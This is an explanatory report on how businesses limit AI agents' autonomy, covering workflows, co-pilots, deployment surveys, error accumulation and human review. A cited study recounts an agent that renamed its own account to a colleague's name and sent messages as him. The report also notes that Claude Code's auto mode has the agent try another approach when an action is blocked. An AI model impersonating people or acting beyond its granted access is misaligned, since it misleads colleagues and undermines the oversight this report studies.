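# Controlled autonomy in production AI agents: drafting, supervised workflows and co-pilots for maintenance engineers

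## What it means to deploy an AI agent within limits

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (a program, such as Claude or GPT, that takes in and produces text) chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. For example, if a customer asks about a refund, a model with access to an order database and a payment system can look up the order and send the money, while a model without these tools can only reply with text.

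Most businesses that run AI agents define much of the job beforehand and let the model decide the rest, rather than giving it an open goal and waiting for the result. This is called bounded autonomy. The agent makes some decisions itself, within limits on its steps, actions, data and authority that it cannot change. Bounded autonomy mostly takes one of three forms: the model drafts text for a person to send, works through fixed stages under supervision, or gathers evidence for a specialist who makes the decision.

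### The agent loop

An agent usually runs in a short loop. The software around the model sends it the instructions, the request, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or the name of a tool to use and its inputs. If the model chooses a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

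Suppose a customer asks why a parcel is late. The model requests the order record and learns that the parcel left the warehouse nine days ago. It requests the carrier's tracking data and learns that the carrier lost the parcel. It then calls the refund tool and writes to the customer. Nobody laid down in advance that a tracking lookup would follow the order lookup, and if the order record had shown an unpaid invoice, the model would probably have gone somewhere else. If a step is one model call or one tool call, this case takes seven: four model calls and three tool calls. (Studies of agents count steps in different ways, so their figures need reading with care.)

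The alternation of reasoning and acting goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a method of prompting language models. ReAct treated a written thought as a special kind of action that leaves the outside world unchanged and so returns no observation. A search or a click does return an observation, which the next thought can take into account. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) later summarized this idea in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writing that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

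In this loop, the model produces a request and ordinary software either runs or rejects it, so the model never accesses the payment system directly. A refund tool that rejects amounts above $50 enforces that limit regardless of what the model writes, while a limit stated only in the instructions depends on the model following it.

### Workflows and agents

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Building effective agents*, a post Anthropic published in December 2024. It divides "agentic systems" into workflows, in which "predefined code paths" connect the model calls and the tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its tools as it goes.

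A workflow for the late parcel might start with a model call that classifies the complaint. If the category is late delivery, code fetches the order and tracking data, a second model call uses them to write a reply, and the reply goes into a queue for staff. The orchestrator, the software that starts each step and stores the state, decides what runs next. If the carrier left the parcel with a neighbour, the workflow can only do what its branches allow for. An agent could look for an explanation, but it could also go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off, in which workflows give predictability on well-defined tasks, while agents give flexibility at a higher cost and with a risk that errors compound.

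The line between workflows and agents is blurrier than the definitions suggest. In one of the designs that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model breaks the task into subtasks nobody defined beforehand, which looks a lot like a model directing its own process. Companies also use the words differently. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, a workflow is the sequence of steps that meets the user's goal, and an agent carries out that sequence independently, whereas Anthropic treats workflows and agents as alternatives. In his note on *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that people who say "agent" tend to assume everyone else shares their definition, and praised Anthropic for stating one and sticking to it. This report uses Anthropic's definition.

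IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's digital regulator, describes most enterprise systems as hybrids of deterministic rules and some autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that structured workflows were the usual design among the teams interviewed. One example is a system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but the agent works on its own within each subtask.

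### Five limits

Autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine manages without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. Ranking these designs on a single scale from less to more autonomous combines the two. People who study robots and other automated machines objected to such rankings well before language models arrived. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* in 2013 in response to a US Defense Science Board report on military autonomy. In the University of Colorado's list of the seven myths, the first is that autonomy has one dimension.

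Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) compare two imaginary agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. One has only a calculator, but it runs in the background and processes large volumes of sums unsupervised. The other has many tools and asks its user for feedback as it works. The calculator agent has more autonomy, in the sense that it operates with less user involvement, although the other can do far more. IMDA likewise separates an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its freedom to decide how to reach a goal.

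Even two dimensions lump a good deal together. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, wants a contract before every run of a coding agent, with separate entries for the goal, the scope, the tools, the stopping condition, the budget and the rules for escalation (passing a case from the agent to a person). For comparing business deployments, five limits cover most of the ground:

- Who sets the goal. Some person or company always does, but goals differ in width. "Classify this email" leaves the model almost nothing to interpret, and "make this page load in under a second" leaves it a lot.
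- Who sets the sequence. Code can fix it, or the model can choose each step. A written procedure in the model's instructions falls somewhere between, because it narrows the choices without enforcing them.
- Which actions are possible. An agent may only read data, or it may also change it, and it may reach a sealed test environment, the company's own systems or outside services. Some agents have a whole computer and browser as their main tool, and then this limit nearly disappears unless something else restores it.
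- How long the agent runs before a stop. The stop may come after a set number of steps, when a budget runs out, or at a checkpoint, where work halts until a person or an automatic test has accepted it.
- Who approves the result. A person may review every action, or only the critical ones, or may merely audit the record afterwards.

The phrase "human in the loop" often covers different kinds of approval. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves it for systems in which the AI drives the decision and calls on people selectively. "AI-in-the-loop" is a better name for systems in which a person makes the decision and the AI supplies information. Many systems now called "human in the loop" are actually AI-in-the-loop.

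### Three patterns, and an open goal

In drafting and summarising, the model produces text and a person decides what to do with it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant for workers who handle refunds, returns and exchanges by chat on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem, such as a question about the status of an exchange, and then a solution, such as speeding up the exchange. Only the worker saw these suggestions, and could send one with a single click, edit it first, or ignore it and type something else.

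By a strict definition, a model that takes no action outside the chat window is barely an agent. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public automation templates, calls such designs "low-autonomy" and distinguishes them from "human-gated" ones, which can act on the outside world only after someone approves.

A supervised multi-step workflow takes a case through stages that people have fixed, and a person makes the decision at one or more of them. The insurer Allianz runs one in Australia for claims on food that spoils in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer in Adelaide who loses AUD 250 of food after a storm. A planner starts the process while a separate component monitors data security. One component checks that the policy covers the loss, a second confirms that there was a storm, a third looks for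 signs of fraud, and a fourth works out the payout. An audit component summarises the results for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. Allianz calls each of the seven components an agent, although in Anthropic's vocabulary most of them look more like stages in a workflow.

Whether a person must approve an agent's work can change even when much else about the business stays the same. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the same insurer settles some simple pet claims in Germany with no person involved.

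A co-pilot gathers evidence and recommends actions to a specialist, who decides what to do and carries it out. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that IBM built for maintenance staff. It works inside a computerised maintenance management system (CMMS), the database where a company records its assets, maintenance history and work orders (the records used to request, schedule and document each job). For a given machine, ordinary code first condenses past work orders, meter readings and the known ways such a machine fails into a packet of evidence. The model uses that packet to write an explanation and recommendations. A separate set of rules checks the model's overall verdict, such as "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". The system does not trigger any action on its own.

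Both the Taobao assistant and the IBM system only write text, so it is fair to ask why they count as separate patterns. On Taobao the text is the work, and once the worker sends it that part of the job is done. An engineer who accepts a diagnosis still has to go and open the motor. (Usage varies here too: Feng and colleagues apply "copilot" to their lowest level of autonomy, where the user does the planning and the agent helps on request.)

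For contrast, Osmani describes coding agents that receive only a goal and a stopping condition. A developer asks for a web page to become usable in under one second, and the agent repeatedly plans, edits, tests and reviews until a measurement shows that it has succeeded. This agent still has limits, but it makes nearly all of the decisions along the way.

| Limit | Drafted reply (Taobao) | Staged claim (Allianz) | Diagnosis (IBM) | Open goal (coding) |
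|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Company: suggest a diagnosis and a solution | Company: assess one food-spoilage claim | Company: explain one machine's condition | Developer: reach a stated outcome |
| Sequence | Worker leads the chat | Fixed stages | Evidence, then explanation, with a rule check | Model chooses each step |
| Possible actions | Write text that only the worker sees | Check the claim and work out a payout, but not pay it | Write findings and advice from the evidence packet | Edit code, run commands and tests |
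| Stop | After each suggestion | Before payment | After one summary | When the goal is met or the budget runs out |
| Approval | Worker, for each message | Claims professional | Engineer, who also acts | Automatic test, often with a later review |

### Capability and latitude

The same model could be used in all four columns of that table. Capability is what a model or system can do, and latitude is what its owner allows it to do. Employers routinely make this distinction, for instance when an employee who could negotiate a contract still needs someone else to sign it.

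In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil twice on a five-level scale, once for capability and once for permission. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", one system can locate a gap in drilling data, work out the cause and start a repair job, which puts it at the fourth level of capability. ExxonMobil permits it only the third level, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a bad repair job can corrupt other data downstream. Another system, a co-pilot for oil-field engineers, can carry out tasks under supervision but is permitted only to give advice, because no outside record can confirm its conclusions and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

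Alibaba, by contrast, gave AI more latitude in customer service. Some months after the trial of the drafting assistant, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a newer system on Taobao that talked to customers itself (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). It handled only standardised problems. Workers had released every message from the drafting assistant, but now a worker monitored each chat and took over only if an algorithm flagged trouble or the worker judged it necessary. The technology had also changed, so this was not simply the same system with more autonomy.

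There is less agreement on how far an agent's capability should limit what it is allowed to do. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling, so their weakest class of system gets only the lowest level of permission. Feng and colleagues hold that a fairly weak agent can run on its own if its task is simple and narrow enough, as their calculator agent does. The ExxonMobil paper makes a similar allowance in passing, which fits poorly with its own ceiling. The problem seems to be that each of its permission levels ties supervision to task breadth, so an agent with a tiny task and no supervisor has no obvious place on the scale. Setting separate limits on supervision and task breadth avoids this.

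*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most attempts to evaluate autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks reveal little about how much freedom an agent has in a given company.

The best direct evidence of a gap between what agents can do and what people let them do comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The longest runs grew steadily across several model releases. Improved capability alone should have produced a jump with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that growing user trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. Anthropic also compared these runs with tests by METR, an organisation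 that evaluates AI models, and concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose. METR's figure describes how long a task would take a human, in a setting without interruptions or real consequences, while Anthropic timed the agent itself as it worked with users who could step in. The comparison therefore suggests a gap but does not show how large it is.

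## What companies have put into production

Companies rarely publish how their agents work, so the evidence that most set tight limits on them comes from a few surveys and one AI developer's usage data. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, is the most detailed account. It surveys people who build agents about how many steps they allow, who checks the results and what obstacles they face. Its data collection ended in November 2025. Consulting firms and news outlets have surveyed businesses since then, but mostly about plans and policies, and they asked executives and buyers more often than engineers.

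### Twenty interviews and 86 systems

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, for 30 to 90 minutes each, at companies ranging from startups to global enterprises. Fourteen teams had an agent in production and six were piloting one with real users. The researchers also ran a 47-question online survey from late July to late October 2025 to check whether the patterns from the interviews held more widely. Of the 306 responses from people who build agents, only 86 described a system in production or in a pilot, and the main results exclude the other 220.

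Respondents could skip any question, so most of the results rest on fewer than 86 answers:

| Subject | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the work | 20 interviewed teams | 16 use a workflow with a sequence set in advance |
| Steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey responses | Fewer than 10 in 68% of systems, fewer than 5 in 47% |
| Ways of checking results (several answers allowed) | 31 survey responses | Human review 74%, a model as judge 52%, fixed rules 42% |
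| Acceptable response time | 53 survey responses | Minutes or longer in 66% of systems |
| Reasons for building the agent (several answers allowed) | 66 survey responses | Higher productivity 80%, fewer hours of human work 72%, lower risk 12% |

### Short runs on fixed paths

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the order of the tasks and let the agent work within it. Some of these systems have more than 20 subtasks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sealed test environment with strict automatic checks on the agent's output.

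The survey results are consistent with this. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent runs for fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it runs for fewer than five. The abstract gives the first limit as "at most 10" and the body as "fewer than 10", so it is unclear whether the 68% includes systems that run for exactly ten steps. The late-parcel case, at seven steps, would fit either version of that limit.

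The parcel case also shows that an agent may stop after seven steps because its job was short, not because it had a tight limit. Pan and colleagues favour the explanation that teams deliberately restrict their agents, and the interviews give this some support. Teams described setting step limits because of the complexity of the problem, the model's unpredictable planning and the time each step takes. Research prototypes in the survey had much higher step counts, and the researchers infer that developers experiment with a lot of autonomy and then reduce it before release. But the prototypes and the deployed systems are different systems, so another possible explanation is that the more ambitious prototypes never reach customers.

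Human review was the most common way of checking an agent's work, used by 74% of the 31 people who answered. Respondents could pick several methods, and 39% combined human review with a model that grades the output, so human review may not be the main check for some of them. The abstract's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation" is therefore stronger than the data supports. In the interviews, teams described experts who check the output during development and again once the system is live, when the agent suggests an action and an expert approves it. Every interviewed team that used a model to grade output also had people review some of the results.

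Of the deployed agents, 92.5% serve people rather than other software. The company's own employees make up 52% of users and external customers 40%. Teams told the interviewers that they start with employees because mistakes do less harm inside the company and an expert is usually nearby to catch them. Pan and colleagues see a human user as a chance for direct oversight. That seems right for an engineer who reads an agent's bug report before acting on it, but a customer on the phone to a voice agent may have no way to tell that an answer is wrong.

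Two further results help to explain why checkpoints are so common. Two-thirds of respondents accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams have systems that can run in the background. A pause for human review costs little when nobody is waiting for the answer. The other result concerns what worries developers. As their top challenge, 38% named core technical performance, a category that includes reliability, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. Developers seem to limit their agents mainly because they do not trust them to get things right every time, and much less because a regulator or a legal department insists on it. (These are engineers' answers, and a legal department might rank the problems differently.)

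### Who took part

Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional network, then widened the search. They advertised the survey at an agent conference and an online course run by Berkeley, at an industry meetup, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They acknowledge that respondents probably skew towards people they know. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe.

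This could bias the results in either direction. People who attend a conference on agents are probably keener on autonomy than the average IT department, so ordinary companies may set even tighter limits. But a company whose agents run with little supervision may not want to discuss them with outside researchers.

The sample is also small. Even if the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The true figure would probably still be a majority, but a later survey that found 60% or 75% would be only weak evidence of a change.

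A bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy these designs is that every system in the main results had already reached a pilot or production, and the study has no comparison group of failed projects. It shows that teams with working agents usually limit them, but not whether the limits are why the agents work, since failed teams may have set the same ones.

### Coding agents run longer, with fewer approvals

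For its February 2026 analysis of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured the length of turns in real use of Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects it fell because many new users arrived and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

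The typical Claude Code turn is still short, and the well-known long runs make up one in a thousand turns. The approval figures show a broader change. By default at the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

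Anthropic suggests that newcomers rarely interrupt because they check each action beforehand, and that with experience they switch to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experience may not be the only cause. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which, as Anthropic notes, would lead to more interruptions anyway.

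Data from Anthropic's own staff are a smaller piece of evidence that less intervention can accompany better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the product were also improving in those months, so the staff may have had less to correct.

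Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers build on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

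Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures can also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see. The sample counts tool calls rather than deployments, so a coding agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as an agent that sends one email. The figures therefore cannot be compared directly with the 68% from the survey of builders, which counts each system once.

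Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, which limits how far the findings carry over to other work. A developer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release. Anthropic cautions that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Pan and colleagues found the same difference in their interviews. Coding agents get quick feedback from compilers and test suites, whereas a team whose agent worked on insurance learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. The freedom developers give Claude Code is therefore a good guide to what people do when output is easy to check, but not to what an insurer will do.

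### Did businesses become more cautious in 2026?

The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed its readers and panel members in July and again in August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share trusting agents to make production changes fell from 75% to 56%, which looks like a sharp turn towards caution (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

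The survey covered changes to code or systems in production, meaning the live systems that a business and its customers use. The 56% combines respondents whose organisations already let certain changes go live after automated tests alone, with no human review, and those whose organisations are building systems to allow this within a year. Only 32% already allowed it, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

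VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July), but this does not explain the drop, because the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. Plumb takes this as a sign of a meaningful shift among the surveyed organisations, but warns that the two samples were separate and self-selected and may not represent the wider market.

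The same article reports that the share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, which is a reason to be more sceptical. Businesses seldom adopt software that quickly, so the August respondents probably differed from the July ones in more than seniority. The rise from 20% to 42% is statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out that VentureBeat reached a different sort of company in August. With only two months of data, either month could be the unusual one.

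The August survey is more useful as a snapshot. About a third of these organisations already let some low-risk changes through unreviewed, and a larger group has no plan to do so. Caution would be understandable, since 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment reported that, in the past year, at least one AI feature or agent had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

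*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) cites a finding by the consulting firm KPMG that the share of technology companies barring autonomous decisions in certain high-risk cases rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. But KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* had already put the share at 64% in the spring. If all three numbers are right, the share fell from 64% in the first quarter to 22% in the second, then rose to 67% in the third.

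Companies are unlikely to have abandoned these rules and then restored them within six months. Chance does not explain the swing either. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026*, which does not print the 22% figure, drew on 100 senior leaders at US companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Two random samples of 100 would rarely differ by more than about 14 points by chance. A change in the wording, the available answers or who responded is more plausible, and "22% to 67%" is not sound evidence of growth.

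KPMG's results for all sectors changed much less. In the first quarter, Cybersecurity Dive reported, 43% of businesses had marked out high-risk uses where agents may not act autonomously. KPMG's figure for the third quarter was 49%. Its second-quarter survey had 204 respondents, and with samples of about that size, a six-point difference could easily be chance. The question also doesn't distinguish between companies that bar agents from a single kind of decision and those that bar them from nearly everything.

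In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026*, 52% of leaders planned to manage the risks of agents over the following 6 to 12 months by having a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action or decision. This was the most common plan, and it resembles what the builders described in 2025, since in both cases a person checks the work near the end.

### How far the 2025 findings still hold

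Agents have spread since Pan and colleagues finished their study. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Wider use does not necessarily mean more autonomy, and the little evidence on newer agents suggests that many still do simple work. In a survey of 500 large businesses by the IT services company Infosys and the analyst firm HfS Research, almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data (quoted in Business Standard, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026).

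Executives may overestimate how well the limits they set on AI agents work. EY (2026) concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that companies' processes and controls were not keeping up with their deployment of autonomous systems.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that by default, users of its coding agent on most individual and team plans would no longer have to approve each action. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another approach when an action is blocked. Anthropic says that in its tests this caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The default on its Enterprise plan had not yet changed in late October. The earlier figures of 20% and 40% for automatic approval date from when manual approval was the default, so they are weak evidence of how people use the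 product now.

For other kinds of work, the step counts from 2025 are probably too low for late 2026, but it is hard to say by how much. The interviewed teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since surpassed. Better models can do longer jobs, which need more steps even if the approval rules stay the same. But some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models because newer ones broke prompts and tests written around how the old ones behaved.

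The broader finding, that people set most of an agent's steps in advance and check the result, is better supported. Sixteen of 20 teams and a majority of survey respondents described some version of this in 2025, and executives were still planning for human validation of outputs in mid-2026. The practice is most likely to have weakened where software can check the result, but an engineer still has to inspect a failing pump to check an agent's diagnosis.

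## Deciding how much freedom to give an agent

Businesses have four main reasons for limiting their agents: errors accumulate over long runs, output takes a lot of work to check, agents lack knowledge that employees have, and someone has to be accountable for the result. All four have some merit, but they justify different limits, and better models weaken some far more than others.

### How errors accumulate

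Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the whole case. The chance of getting every step right is then 0.98 raised to the power of the number of steps. Over 20 steps that is about 67%, so the agent fails about a third of its cases.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
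| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Now suppose a reviewer looks at the work after every five steps, and catches and repairs 90% of the blocks that have gone wrong. Without review, a block of five steps succeeds 90.4% of the time. The reviewer rescues nine-tenths of the remaining 9.6%, which brings each block to 99.0%, and four such blocks in a row succeed 96% of the time. In general, if p is the success rate per step, n the number of steps, k the number of steps in a block and c the share of failed blocks that the reviewer repairs:

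success = [1 − (1 − c) × (1 − p^k)]^(n/k)

A reviewer who repairs half of the failed blocks raises the success rate to 82%. Without a reviewer, the agent would achieve the same success rate if its error rate per step fell from 2% to 1%.

A single check at the end that repairs 90% of failures gives a 97% success rate with a quarter as many reviews, so splitting the review into four doesn't help by itself. Stopping every five steps helps because a reviewer probably catches a larger share of the errors in a short piece of work than in a long one. An error found at step 5 also leaves less to undo and may not have reached a customer yet.

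### Steps that depend on each other

Real steps are rarely independent, so the formula is only a starting point. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks, each at increasing lengths. Success declined roughly as the formula predicts in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. On the task closest to agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two links, but only 27% of the time with 16.

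These were small or old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the shape of the decline matters more than the numbers. Mittal's projections for longer jobs are also hard to use. They put success over eight steps at 42%, but Mittal says they are based on an average per-step reliability of 0.61, which would give 2%.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that some models decline faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks, from which the formula predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, since an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it.

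But correlation alone should have the opposite effect. If errors cluster in the same runs, more runs have no errors, so more succeed than the formula predicts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in two models playing games, where multiplying the success rates of the steps understated success over anything longer than a few steps. A more likely cause of a faster decline is that accuracy falls during a run. In Mittal's long runs, it fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The faster decline isn't universal either. Across all ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, success on the long tasks averaged 50.5%, well above the roughly 34% that the formula gives.

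The formula also treats every error as final, but agents often correct themselves. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, had models play a support worker at a simulated computer shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", a brand the database stored without the space. Three models got an empty search result and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the empty result was unexpected and searched by product name. If an agent corrects half of its errors, a 98% success rate per step becomes 99%.

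Agents also miss many chances to recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. The first error typically came 18% of the way through the run, which suggests that reviewing the plan could be more useful than reviewing the finished work again.

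The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. A checkpoint is therefore more useful before the agent changes anything outside itself than afterwards.

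### The cost of checking

A firm can catch errors only if it can recognise them, and that is often the harder problem. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced practice it had in production:

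| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company provides assistants that help developers | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing logs | 4 |
| 3 | Agents delegate subtasks to one another under human direction | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | Agents build or maintain whole systems | 0 |

Four of the 12 companies had experimented with more advanced systems than they used in production. One of them, in a safety-regulated industry, had built a set of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. A person evaluated only the final result. Safety work requires documented limits on how a tool behaves, and the company could not supply them for a system whose output varies from one run to the next.

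The researchers call this separation a "capability–deployment verification gap" and divide it into two parts. The first is information asymmetry, where the agent lacks some of the context that determines whether its output is right. The second is qualification absence, where no automatic check can establish at scale that the output does what people intended. Compilers and tests catch some faults, but code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing, so people check it. One company requires two evaluators for each code review. Two participants said that for complex or niche tasks, writing the code from scratch was faster than checking and debugging the model's code.

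However, only four companies showed a gap between experiments and production. The other eight reported no experiments more advanced than their production use, so they may not have tried any. The researchers recruited through professional networks and relied on participants' accounts rather than observing the work. Still, software is probably a favourable case, since code is easier to check than most work. The researchers note that even in software, automatic checks are weaker for requirements and architecture.

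Better models don't automatically fix this. They make fewer errors, but knowing that bad risk assessments are rarer doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell them from good ones.

### Missing knowledge and responsibility

The companies in the Chalmers study had internal programming languages, definitions and protocols that hardly appear in any model's training data. Different people maintained their documentation in separate places. One participant called it unfair to compare agents with developers, because "the agents do not have all the information." At one company, a standard document search answered direct questions about well-organised material, but not questions that spanned requirements, regulations and code. A more elaborate search did better, although people had to define its boundaries for each use. Confidentiality rules made things worse by often forcing companies to use smaller models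 on their own machines.

Some failures look like missing knowledge even though the model has the information it needs. In the simulated shop, Ritchie and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It skipped a message from a parent who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had already arrived. Everything it needed was in the ticket, so a better model should get this right. But no model can know about a discount that a sales manager agreed over the phone and never wrote down.

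An agent's lack of knowledge justifies human review only if the reviewer has that knowledge. If the clerk who approves a refund has only the information the agent has, the approval adds little, and connecting the agent to the right database would probably help more.

Responsibility also gives only limited support to the argument for human approval. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) cites Air Canada, whose chatbot gave wrong guidance on bereavement fares. The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, and it would have been just as responsible if an employee had read the wrong answer and sent it. Liability gives a company reason to prevent expensive errors and keep good records, but human approval helps only to the extent that it catches errors. The argument is stronger where a rule requires a named person's approval or documented evidence about the tool, as in the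 safety-regulated company.

The case for limiting an agent's freedom is strongest where an error can hurt someone, because an apology and a refund can't undo the harm. James Alan Miller, an editor at TechTarget, points out that a bad recommendation in a factory can affect equipment, downtime and the people working around the machines.

### The case for more freedom

Many current limits on agents were set when models were much weaker. GPT-5.2, the best model Ritchie and colleagues tested in December 2025, failed about 40% of 150 workplace tasks. They concluded that companies' step limits reflected real limits in the models' abilities. A company that accepted this argument then should at least retest it now.

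The Remote Labor Index shows how fast agents are improving. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analyses, each with a professional's finished work. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, at 41.3%.

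Scores on office work have risen similarly. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test of whole workflows in areas such as sales, support and finance, which is scored by whether the business records end up in the right state. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

The Center for AI Safety also found that success rates on the index were no lower for projects that took professionals longer. This suggests that small errors do not inevitably ruin long jobs. If they did, the longest projects should have failed most often.

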